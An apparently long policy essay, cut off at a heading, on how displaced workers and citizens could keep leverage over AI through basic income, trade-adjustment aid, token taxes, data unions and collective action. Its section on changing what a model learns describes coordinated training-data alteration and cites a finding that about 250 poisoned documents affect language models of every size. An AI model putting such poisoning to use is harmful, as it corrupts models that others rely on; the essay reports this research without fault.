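In an experiment that began in January 2017, Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years, even if they stopped looking for work or found a job. This was about the same as their unemployment benefit, so those who stayed out of work got little or no extra money. Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024), in *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, matched 655 of the recipients to electronic voting records from the 2017 local elections. Their turnout was about 3 percentage points higher than the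 control group's 36%. Among people who vote only sometimes, it was 6 to 8 points higher, and the effect persisted in the national election after the payments had ended.

The increase in voting seems to have come from people who remained unemployed. Those who found a job and kept the payment on top of their wages did not vote more, although the small numbers make that comparison uncertain. Surveys suggest that an unconditional payment raised people's trust in politics and their belief that they could affect it. How a government pays people may therefore matter more than how much it pays them. But the recipients could not save the scheme, which ended on schedule after support for it faded within the governing coalition.

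Other studies mostly find small effects:

- **Alaska's dividend.** James, Rivera and Smith (2025), in *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, found that a dividend 10% larger, or about $190 more, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 points, mainly among the young and poor.
- **An earlier Alaskan payment.** The state once paid $100 a month to long-term residents aged 65 and over. In a preliminary draft, Mahdavi (2019), in *Do carbon dividends decrease political participation?*, found that people who got their first payment just before the 1976 election were 10 to 20 points less likely to vote than those who got it just after. The sample was only 448 registered voters.
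- **Norwegian lottery prizes.** Geys and Sørensen (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout*, found that a win shortly before an election raised turnout by 1.6 to 1.9 points, a small part of the gap between rich and poor.
- **Payments to American families.** *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* found that unconditional payments did not change how often parents voted, but children from poorer families voted more when they grew up.

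All of these studies measured voting or attitudes, not whether governments did more of what the recipients wanted. Higher turnout would do little to make up for lost leverage if politicians had less reason to care about the election result.

### Aid for workers who lost jobs to trade

The United States has already tried to compensate workers for a policy that made the country richer at their expense. John F. Kennedy won union support in his 1960 presidential campaign by promising to help people who lost their jobs to imports. In 1962, Congress lowered trade barriers and created Trade Adjustment Assistance. The program and unemployment insurance together could pay displaced workers up to 75% of their old wage for a year, and longer during training.

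In the programme's first six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). They approved 81% in 1980, but fewer than 15% in each of the next two years, after Ronald Reagan became president. Imports from China eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, when the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year. Unions had long called it "burial insurance". Congress let it lapse in 2022, as one might expect when the people promised help have little power to enforce the promise.

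Workers who did get help probably benefited. Early evaluations were discouraging, and one in 2012 found that participants had less total income because training had kept them out of work. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient or strict investigators. Those who retrained gave up about $10,000 while they studied but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Another study found that wage insurance, which topped up the pay of older workers who took worse jobs, raised their earnings by $18,000 over four years and more than paid for itself.

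The aid also affected politics. According to Equitable Growth, Yotam Margalit found that job losses to foreign competition reduced the president's vote in 2004 more than other job losses did. The effect was larger in places where officials had rejected a larger share of applications for aid. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc examined 25 years of data and found that counties with more successful applications later made fewer requests for protection from imports. Rejected applications had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that higher approval rates were associated with slightly fewer votes for Donald Trump in 2016.

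Kim and Pelc's finding can support either side of the argument about AI. Perhaps workers asked for less protection because the aid had made up for much of their loss. But if aid to a few people makes a whole county demand less protection, it could also work like a buyout and leave everyone else without an ally. Equitable Growth notes that politicians used the programme as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have saved jobs.

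Applicants had to prove that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Proving that AI was responsible would often be harder, and nearly impossible for a young person whom no firm had hired. Equitable Growth therefore recommends strong support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those whom AI harms most. It also suggests that workers in high-risk occupations should qualify automatically when they lose their jobs.

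### Who could take it back

The main objection to compensation is that it makes people depend on the payer, so it makes sense to ask who could withdraw what each proposal provides. The answers below are judgements and would vary between countries.

| Proposal | What it restores | Who could withdraw it | How easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Income, and some freedom to refuse bad work | The legislature, or a governor with a veto | Easily, in one budget |
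| Universal capital | Income, and a say if the shares carry votes | The legislature can stop new grants; owners can sell | Hard once people own the shares |
| Token tax | Revenue for the state, which may or may not share it | The legislature, under pressure from AI companies and foreign governments | Easily |
| Worker seats on boards | A say for employees | The legislature, or an employer that cuts its staff | Slowly by law, faster by automation |
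| Bargaining rights | A say and often income, for employees | The legislature, and sometimes the president | Fairly easily for public employees, harder for others |
| Citizens' assemblies | A say for residents in general | The government that convenes them | Very easily, unless a law requires them |

Basic income has mostly appeared in temporary trials. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) review American pilots using a database that counts any programme of regular, unconditional cash payments. A permanent national scheme would have far more defenders than a pilot, but a single veto halved Alaska's dividend despite statewide support.

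Property is harder to take away than a payment. From 2005 the British government put at least £250 into an investment account for each new child. A new government ended the grants after the 2010 election, but children who already had accounts kept them. However, people given universal capital may sell it. In 1992 Russia gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply or put them in funds that failed, and managers and a few rich investors gained control. Shares also differ in voting power. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a class of listed shares with no votes, so citizens could own a large part of the company and have no say in what it did.

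A token tax is a way to raise money, and could pay for any of the other proposals. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose adding a percentage to the bill, so that a 10% tax on $1 of use would raise ten cents. They quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that shows why governments may need a new source of revenue. The most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income, is

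(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% when capital gets 40% of income, but under 10% when capital gets 90%.

The customer's country would collect the tax, wherever the model runs. Argentina could tax Argentinians' use of an American model, even if the company booked its profits elsewhere. The companies that run the data centres would count the tokens. If they could not verify the count, they would charge a standard rate based on average use, and inspectors could examine the model as a last resort. Researchers have not yet solved the first two steps, because a company can hide some of the tokens a model uses while it reasons. Firms that run open models on their own computers would also be hard to tax.

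Another weakness of the design is that it would tax only final consumers. Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment, so an insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no tax on it. The revenue might also be modest at first. If 50 million adults spent $20 billion a year on AI services, a 10% tax would raise $40 a year for each of them.

A tax on consumers gives the government some reason to care whether people have money to spend. But if the government provides that money, it gets back at most about ten cents of each dollar that people spend on AI. Small countries might also be unable to keep the tax, since the United States has threatened tariffs over taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries adopt it together, before their governments lose the incentive to look after citizens.

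Worker seats on boards give people a say without any payment. German companies with more than 2,000 employees must generally give employees' representatives half the seats on their supervisory board, although the chair, whom shareholders can choose, has the casting vote. Companies with between 500 and 2,000 employees give them a third. A company that cut its staff to 1,900 through automation could therefore reduce its workers' share of the board, and one that cut its staff to 400 could usually remove their seats altogether. Board seats also don't reliably raise workers' pay. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared German companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform ended the one-third rule for some new firms, and found no effect on wages.

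A government can quickly end its own employees' bargaining rights. In March 2025 President Trump ended collective bargaining at many federal agencies by executive order, citing national security. Private employers can't do that, but a right to bargain loses much of its value if the employer no longer needs the workers.

Citizens' assemblies don't depend on anyone's job, because organisers choose residents by lot. The members hear evidence and recommend what the government should do. In Ireland an assembly's work led to the 2018 referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals without filtering them, but he rejected some and parliament weakened others. Kulveit and colleagues add that giving citizens more power over the state would not be a complete defence, because if AI had distorted the culture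 in which citizens form their opinions, the state would be more exposed to that distortion.

### Payments that carry a say

Money can make up for lost wages and for much of the damage to shops and landlords in a town that loses its main employer. A young person who has never had a job would gain more from a subsidy that led an employer to hire them than from a cheque, because the job would also give them experience. Money can't restore people's leverage or replace a say in how a government uses AI, but payments can be designed to support organisations and votes that people would otherwise lack.

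In Denmark, Sweden and Finland, workers have traditionally got unemployment insurance through state-subsidised funds linked to trade unions. This gives people a personal reason to join a union, which Olson thought large groups needed, and it has helped to keep union membership high. Similarly, a government could pay part of an AI dividend through associations that residents chose and could leave, but it could also weaken those associations later. Sweden raised the cost of belonging to its insurance funds in 2007, and the share of employees in unions fell from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008.

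Since 2017, Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers before city elections, which they can give only to candidates who accept limits on fundraising. A national scheme could let people give similar vouchers to groups that monitor how the government uses AI. If a million people each gave $25 a year, these groups would receive $25 million annually, and officials would not decide which groups got the money.

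A public fund could go further if it held voting shares in AI companies. Residents would receive the dividends but could not sell the shares, which would avoid what happened in Russia. An assembly chosen by lot could decide how the fund voted, for example on whether a company should sell surveillance systems to the police. Because residents would benefit from the company's profits, the assembly might hesitate to vote against a lucrative contract. The law would also have to protect the dividend and the assembly's votes, whereas Alaska's constitution protects only its fund's capital. If cutting the dividend or removing the assembly's votes required a referendum, a government short of money would need approval from the people who stood to lose them.

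## Organising the people whose data trains AI

A public fund would need a government to set it up. Some economists and technologists think people could build their own leverage sooner, because almost everyone already supplies something AI companies need. People write reviews, post photographs, answer strangers' questions and correct chatbots' mistakes, and companies train models on the results. If enough people could withhold this material together, citizens would not have to rely on translators or dockworkers to win protection for everyone.

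### Data as work

Technology companies mostly treat data as a by-product that belongs to whoever collects it. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues argue that this gives users little reason to supply good data and distributes the gains unequally. They propose treating data at least partly as labour that companies would have to pay for. The largest companies have little reason to agree, since they face few rival buyers and now get the data free. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues therefore look to competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" to counter the companies' power. The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl made a similar case in their book *Radical Markets* (2018), comparing data work to the unpaid work women have long done at home.

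An individual user can't negotiate with a company that has a billion others. In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (Harvard Business Review, 2018), Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier therefore proposed that organisations called "mediators of individual data" bargain on users' behalf. Other writers call these organisations data coalitions or data unions.

A union for the users of a question-and-answer website might work like this. Each member gives the union the exclusive right to license their posts, so that an AI company can't make separate offers to members. The members vote on what to ask for, or choose delegates to decide. The union then negotiates over what the company may use the data for, what it must report and how much it will pay. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) expect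 these to be the main subjects of such talks. Afterwards the union's staff check the reports and pass on any money. If the talks fail, the union refuses a licence and the members stop posting, which is called a data strike.

Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* imagines a future in which the law requires these unions to be controlled by their members. People who dislike their union's decisions can join another, but their choice can also determine which online services they can use. Members would therefore have to give something up in a data strike, as workers do in an ordinary strike.

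Competition law is another obstacle. Independent sellers who agree on a price may be breaking it, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to set out which kinds of joint bargaining over data are legal.

### Why one person's data sells for so little

People could also try to sell their data without a union. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains why most would get very little. One person's data also reveals information about similar people, who then have less privacy left to protect and will accept a lower price for their own data.

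Take two neighbours, Ann and Ben, and a company that wants to predict how much each would pay for insurance. Each of them would want $200 to let the company know the exact answer. One person's data is an imperfect guide that halves the company's uncertainty about that person, so if Ann were the only seller, she would want at least $100. If both sell, the lowest price each will accept is

v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²)),

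where v is the $200 and ρ is the correlation between Ann's answer and Ben's, which is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they are exactly alike. With a correlation of 0.9, the price is about $44. The company gets both people's data for $89, which is less than Ann would have charged if Ben had refused to sell.

Ann accepts so little because she has already lost about $81 worth of privacy through Ben's data, and selling her own data loses her only $44 more. She and Ben each receive $44 for a total privacy loss of $125.

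If Ann and Ben bargained together, they could refuse anything below $125 each. A company that valued exact knowledge at $300 a person could afford to pay up to $188. But it could break an informal pact by offering Ann $101, after which Ben would settle for $45, so a data union would need exclusive rights to its members' data.

The problem gets much worse with more people. In the same model, n identical people would each accept v/(n(n + 1)). A thousand people would each accept a fiftieth of a cent, or 20 cents in total.

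Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem. They suggest that an intermediary could remove whatever each person's data reveals about others before passing it on. That might work for insurance, but it would often ruin data for training AI, because a language model learns mainly from what people's writing has in common. Giving each person legal ownership of their data wouldn't help much either. RadicalxChange's *Data Coalitions and Escrow Agents* describes the likely result as a race to the bottom, in which people who expect someone else to sell try to sell first, and for less.

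*Too Much Data* is about personal information, but writers of ordinary text face a similar difficulty. A company that already has a thousand explanations of how to bleed a radiator doesn't need another. A novelist, or the only person who has recorded a dying dialect, is harder to replace. Vincent and colleagues add that because anyone can copy information almost for free, competition pushes its price towards zero unless the law or an organised group of sellers prevents this.

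### Money or control

Even a successful union might not win much money for each member. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. At that rate, a deal for five per cent of revenue would bring in $3.4 billion a year, or $3.40 per person if a billion people had contributed data. Similar deals with ten companies of that size would bring each person $34 a year. Hardly anyone would strike for that, and sending out the payments might use up much of the money.

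If the $3.4 billion were divided unequally, with half going to the million people with the most valuable data, those people would receive $1,700 each and everyone else would receive $1.70. A campaign for payment would therefore appeal mainly to professional writers, artists and other specialists, whose losses are already concentrated.

Control doesn't shrink as more people share it. If a union won a promise that a company would never use people's conversations to target political advertising, the promise would be worth as much to each of a billion members as to each of a thousand. Oliver and Marwell thought a large group could be an advantage in winning this kind of benefit. If the union also kept one per cent of the $3.4 billion, it would have $34 million a year for lawyers and for engineers who could check that companies kept their promises.

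But people who won't organise for $3.40 may not organise for a billionth of a say either, so joining would have to take almost no effort. A law might, for example, require people to choose a data union when they open an account, much as some employers ask new staff to choose a pension fund.

Paying people for training data can also weaken the control they already have. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a website that sells creators' work alongside AI-generated content. Suppose a photographer will stay on the site only if she earns at least $1,000 a year from it. If the site pays nothing for training data, it has to price photographs so that she earns that much from sales, or she will leave and take her pictures with her. If it pays her $1,200 a year from its AI revenue, she will stay even if she sells nothing. The site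 can then raise the price of photographs, and more customers will choose AI images.

In the model, the creator with lower-quality work loses all her sales when the site has to pay for data, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. As AI improves, the other creator loses sales too. Both earn more than they would without the payments, but customers are worse off. A right to refuse training doesn't prevent this, because both creators choose to take the money.

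The result depends on the site's AI being unable to make money without creators' work, and on the site losing that work when they leave. Where a company can keep a permanent copy, unpaid creators have less protection than the model implies. Still, the model shows how a payment can replace a threat to leave. The photographer, who could once withdraw customers as well as pictures, can now withdraw only the pictures.

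### Changing what a model learns

People can also influence a model without negotiating with the company that trains it. In algorithmic collective action, members of a group coordinate changes to their own data so that a model learns something they want. Some American couriers for the delivery company DoorDash tried a simple version in their #DeclineNow campaign, urging each other to reject any job that paid less than $7 so that the company's software would learn to offer more.

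Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large such a group needs to be. Their simplest case is a classifier, a program that sorts items such as job applicants' profiles into categories. Group members add a harmless but unusual signal to their data, such as a rare formatting mark, and give their items the label they want the classifier to learn. The group succeeds when the classifier gives that label to new items with the signal. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of this field, states the result as

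S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ.

Here α is the group's share of the people whose data trains the classifier, ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary data that contains the signal, and S(α) is the probability of success. If one ordinary item in a thousand contains the signal, a group of 1% succeeds at least 90% of the time and a group of 0.2% at least half the time. If only one in ten thousand does, a group of 0.1% succeeds at least 90% of the time. A small group can succeed because its members supply most of the few items that contain the signal. The formula assumes that the company chooses the best possible classifier for the data it sees, but similar results hold for imperfect ones.

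Hardt and colleagues tested whether a group of freelancers could influence a language model by altering their CVs. They used nearly 30,000 CVs from an online job platform and trained the model more than 2,000 times to identify each freelancer's skills. When the group could change both the text and the skill labels, it controlled the model's output by altering fewer than 125 CVs, or under 0.5% of the training set. Real freelancers often can't choose their labels. When the group could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the CVs in the targeted skill category. It could then get that skill included in the model's predictions, but not reliably ranked first. Longer training made the model easier to influence.

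These experiments assumed that people would cooperate. Hardt and colleagues also calculate who would join, and reach much the same conclusion as Olson. Suppose full success is worth $100 to a member and joining costs $20. If outsiders get half the benefit, a person gains by joining once the group's chance of success exceeds 40%. The group can then grow by itself, but somebody has to bring it to that point first. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, a person never gains by joining.

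Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) later examined more realistic conditions in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, and developed a way for members to pool their data and estimate their chances before they take any risk. The number of members matters as well as their share of users. One per cent of a million users is 10,000 people, who can make estimates about ten times as precise as 100 people can, which is one per cent of 10,000 users. Large platforms may therefore be more vulnerable than small ones.

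In real campaigns, members also make mistakes, and several groups may act at once. *Sync or Sink* (2025) extends the theory to groups whose members don't all follow the plan correctly. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) looks at groups with different goals that act on the same system and may unintentionally interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and on how far their goals agree. A follow-up by the same team, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), shows how each group can calculate a guaranteed level of success while knowing only part of what the others are doing, and checks the guarantees on artificial data and US census data.

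Companies can respond to this organising by changing how they train their models. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies groups trying to influence a model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. This protects individuals but makes it harder for them to influence the model together.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 altered documents could affect large language models of every size tested. Fraudsters can exploit the same weakness, so companies have good reason to look for and remove coordinated changes to training data, whatever the motive.

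This would probably not do much for people with diffuse losses. If 125 freelancers can push their own profiles up a ranking, other freelancers move down without having had any say. A group that can teach a model to associate a mark with a label gains no influence over whether an employer uses the model, or what for. The method seems most useful to workers such as the couriers, who want one specific change from one company.

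### Who gets the money today

Data unions on the scale that Lanier and Weyl imagined don't exist yet, but some smaller organisations do. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store their health data and decide which research projects may use it, but doesn't pay them for it. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) proposes tools that would make data unions easier to form, and notes that online markets for data have struggled to set prices and check quality.

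Collective licensing is more advanced in music, where societies have collected royalties for songwriters for over a century. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM began offering AI companies a licence to train on its members' songs, in return for fees that it passes on to songwriters and publishers. STIM already had members, which is a big advantage over a new data union that has to recruit them.

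Website owners have organised too. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that Reddit, Yahoo and other companies backed in September 2025, lets a site publish machine-readable terms for the crawlers that AI companies use to copy web pages. A site can ask for a fee each time a crawler copies a page or each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. An associated non-profit offers to negotiate for many sites at once. AI companies can ignore these terms, so some sites also rely on Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of the web. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a system that blocks crawlers unless their operators pay.

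These charges go to whoever runs the site. Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google in 2024 for a reported $60 million a year, and the people who wrote the posts received none of it. According to Luo and colleagues, Reddit and Meta both make training rights a condition of using their services. Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, shares AI revenue with its contributors through a fund, but publishers' licensing deals have mostly left freelancers out.

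So far, payment for data has mainly strengthened intermediaries. Website owners may use their new leverage to demand things that would also help users, such as a link to the source of an answer, but they have no duty to. If Reddit's users wanted a say in how AI companies used their posts, they would first have to bargain with Reddit.

### Owning what workers know

Employees supply particularly valuable data. A firm can record how its best claims handler deals with difficult cases and train an AI system to do the same, and it may then no longer need the claims handler. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) calls this "expertise theft" and points out that few people would willingly train an apprentice whose job was to replace them. The paper argues that the law should help workers own their skills and creative output, so that they have more control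 over how firms use their expertise and more reason to keep developing it.

The proposal is only a few paragraphs long and leaves the form of ownership open. An individual right would probably be weak, for the same reason that Ann and Ben sold for so little. If ten claims handlers do similar work, the firm needs only one or two of them to agree. The firm could also make consent a condition of hiring, as websites make it a condition of use.

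A right that employees exercised together would be harder for employers to avoid. In Germany, an employer with an elected works council needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. A similar rule could require the council's consent before a firm trained AI on recordings of its staff. The council might give consent in return for a promise of no dismissals, a share of the savings or a limit on what the system may do. But it would represent only the firm's own employees, and the finished system could replace people at other firms who had no part in the deal.

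### Old archives and synthetic data

A strike works best when the employer has no stock to sell, but AI companies have already copied much of the public web, and a data strike can't take it back. In May 2024, after the programming site Stack Overflow agreed to supply data to OpenAI, some users deleted or defaced their own answers in protest. The site, whose terms give it a permanent licence to whatever people post, restored the answers and suspended some of the protesters.

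Models also get only slightly worse when a few people withdraw their data. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls slowly as the amount of training text grows, roughly in proportion to that amount raised to the power −0.095. On that estimate, losing a random 1% of the text would raise the error by about 0.1%, and losing half would raise it by about 7%. Companies can make up some of the loss with synthetic data, which AI models produce. This works especially well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right.

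Archives go out of date, however, and a model can't generate a reliable account of last week's court rulings or of how patients are reacting to a new drug. AI companies still pay for knowledge they can't get elsewhere. Mercor, a start-up that finds specialists to help train models, was reportedly seeking a $10 billion valuation in September 2025 (*The Economics of AI Training Data*, 2025). Specialists could ask for more than wages if they organised, but they are a small, well-paid group, and many compete for the same assignments.

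Ordinary users probably have more leverage as customers than as suppliers of data. If a million people who each paid $20 a month for a chatbot cancelled together, the company would lose $240 million a year. If they instead stopped the company from training on their conversations, and it had a billion other users, its next model would be almost exactly as good.

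## What threatened workers ask for

Cancelling a chatbot subscription or withholding data works only if a great many people with small stakes act together. People who fear for their jobs have more reason to act, but whether anyone else benefits depends partly on whether these workers ask for rules that cover everyone or just for security for themselves.

### Slower change or compensation

In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,100 people in Spain's workforce in late 2018 to find out whether workers would rather have compensation or slower change. Of the roughly 1,000 who answered a question about their own job prospects over the next five years, 53% expected new technology to help and 19% expected it to do harm. In a control group, 66% wanted the government to speed up the adoption of technology at work, and fewer than 5% wanted it to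 slow adoption down.

The worried minority were more supportive of slowing technology. On a 100-point scale, the most worried people scored 28 points higher than the least worried, after adjusting for age, education, income and occupation. They were no keener than others on higher unemployment benefits or social spending, both of which the questions tied to higher taxes.

An experiment by Gallego and colleagues produced a similar result. They prompted a random third of the sample to think about technology's effect on their jobs before answering the policy questions. Among people likely to be pessimistic about that effect, the prompt raised support for slower technological change but not for compensation. This result is less certain than a simple comparison would be, because the researchers had to use a statistical model to predict who in the control group was pessimistic.

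These answers count against the idea that threatened workers mostly want money. A slower pace in all workplaces would also preserve other people's jobs and leverage, even if each supporter was thinking only of their own. But the survey's options did not include a buyout. Higher unemployment benefits for everyone, which workers would help pay for through their taxes, are much less attractive than payments reserved for one group, like those that tobacco growers and longshoremen received.

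Many of the workers most exposed to AI don't feel threatened by it. In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) found in surveys and new experiments from Western Europe that people in more exposed occupations support redistribution less. They are also less likely to support the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall argues that they expect the gains in pay from AI to outweigh the risk to their jobs.

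Suppose an analyst on €60,000 expects AI to raise her pay by 10%, and sees a 3% chance that it will cost her a year's salary instead. Her expected gain is

0.97 × €6,000 − 0.03 × €60,000 = €4,020.

She has little reason to pay more tax for a better safety net. If she came to think the risk was 20%, her expected loss would be €7,200, and she might change her mind. Lall's finding therefore describes people at risk, most of whom still have their jobs, and it could reverse quickly.

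Researchers also disagree about how exposure to AI affects people's politics. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* finds that exposed workers in 26 European countries are more likely to support the radical right. It measures exposure by comparing patents with the tasks in each job. For *Rage against the machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) ran an experiment with 1,041 adults in Britain. Those who had direct contact with generative AI liked it more and felt no greater risk to themselves, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. Some people evidently want protection for others without feeling they need it themselves.

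### Broad support and few signatures

More people want politicians to intervene on AI than say they would sign a petition about it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% said they would sign a petition on the subject. The other participants first read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician. The table compares their answers with the control group's.

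| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |

A warning about jobs persuaded people that the government should act, but did not make them more willing to act themselves. Only about 3% of the sample signed a Change.org petition, although the researchers could offer the link only at the end of the survey, which may have deterred some people. About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found that the statements no longer had any effect on policy preferences.

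Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians have avoided the subject. They also found that the statements generally drew people towards a balanced petition and away from the optimistic and pessimistic ones, but made people in occupations highly exposed to AI more polarised. The workers hit hardest may therefore respond to political campaigns differently from the average voter, though the survey predates most of the recent progress in AI.

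Newer polls also show broad support for general rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, reports on a Republican pollster's October 2026 survey of 1,005 likely voters, in which each of ten proposals won at least 73% support in both Iowa and Ohio. About 86% wanted the government to test AI systems before release, and 67% wanted reasonable safety measures even if the United States was not always first in AI. In a union poll of 1,588 workers, more than 90% supported human oversight of employment decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA*.

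People can easily agree with a safeguard when a pollster doesn't mention its downsides. How they rank AI against their other concerns is a better sign of how much they care. Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (May 2026) discussed a survey in which AI came 29th among the issues Americans considered most important.

Campaigners hope to change this by talking about work and family. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and the risk of human extinction had the least. But researchers in Vienna and Munich found that seeing AI as a job killer makes people less satisfied with democracy and less likely to take part in debates about future technology, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences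 attitudes towards democracy*. If that effect is common, job loss, one of the most noticeable harms of AI, could make people less willing to defend their influence.

AI could also become a partisan issue. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a North American study in which beliefs about who gains from AI tended to follow existing political divisions. General rules now have support from voters in both parties, so a partisan split would make them harder to pass.

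None of these surveys asked workers to choose between strong protection for their own occupation and weaker protection for everyone in exposed occupations, although the argument about buyouts depends on that choice. A researcher could ask translators whether they would prefer a rule that gave only translators a 90% chance of keeping their work for five years, or one that gave everyone in exposed occupations a 60% chance. By varying the percentages, the researcher could estimate how much security workers would give up to protect others. The answers might still not predict what workers' representatives ask for, because unions and professional bodies usually do the negotiating and may not want what their members want.

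### Why the breadth of an organisation matters

Olson returned to this subject in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He argued that broad organisations have less reason to make selfish demands, because their members bear more of the harm those demands cause. Suppose a union wins a rule worth $100 million to its members that costs the country $1 billion. If the members make up 1% of the country, they pay about $10 million of that cost as customers and taxpayers, and come out $90 million ahead. If they make up half the country, they pay $500 million and would have been better off without the rule. In general, a rule benefits the members as long as

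C / G < 1 / s,

where C is its cost to the country, G is what the members gain from it, and s is their share of the population.

The same reasoning makes a broad organisation harder to buy off. In the earlier bargaining example, a group with $3 billion at stake would drop its campaign for a general rule in return for $1.0 billion, because it ignored the public's $6 billion loss. If its members were a third of the public, they would bear $2 billion of that loss themselves, and would want at least

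0.4 × ($3 billion + $2 billion) − $0.2 billion = $1.8 billion.

If they were the whole public, they would want $3.4 billion. Industry could afford only $3.2 billion, so there would be no deal.

American unions include both narrow and broad organisations, and construction unions are the clearest narrow case because the spread of AI gives their members work. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and accounted for all of that month's growth in private non-residential building. A coalition of 14 construction unions announced a partnership with OpenAI to train workers in March, and a labour agreement for a data centre campus in Michigan in April. Its member unions have led opposition to moratoriums on new data centres.

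The main national federation, the AFL-CIO, has a much broader programme. Its *Resolution 7* (2026), from its June convention, calls for laws in every state to protect people from discrimination, invasions of privacy and other harms, on and off the job. It would also stop public agencies from letting AI decide people's rights. In separate principles, the federation says workers should be able to overrule AI decisions without retaliation, and AI companies should be liable when their systems harm the public. These demands would protect influence as well as income, and many would cover people who have never joined a union. Other demands are narrower, such as payment for copyrighted work and a central role for unions in training.

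Olson's arithmetic can't fully explain this difference. The AFL-CIO's unions have about 15 million members, or roughly 9% of American workers, so by his formula it could still gain from rules that cost the country up to 11 times what its members received. It probably asks for broad rules partly because it needs allies. Its name appears alongside those of consumer, civil rights and AI safety groups on a letter to Congress published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions.

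The federation also has to keep its member unions together, which limits what it can ask for. At the June convention, union leaders wanted action on AI but opposed a moratorium on data centres because it would cost construction workers jobs, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). The president of the office workers' union, whose members AI might replace, instead wants unions to unite against data centres. The dispute suggests that a federation demands general rules most readily when no powerful member union would lose by them.

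Some unions link their members' jobs to other people's interests. In the 2026 resolution *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, delegates of AFSCME, the main union of state and local government employees, complained that officials use AI as an excuse to cut services as well as jobs. According to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*, the president of the American Federation of Teachers has gone further and called for strict AI safety policies, citing warnings that AI agents could escape control. Her union also runs a training programme for teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

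She and the president of the Teamsters both support Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), which would make the AI industry pay for job training and a stronger safety net. The bill would also cover displaced workers outside unions, but it would mainly protect income.

### Unions that act for outsiders

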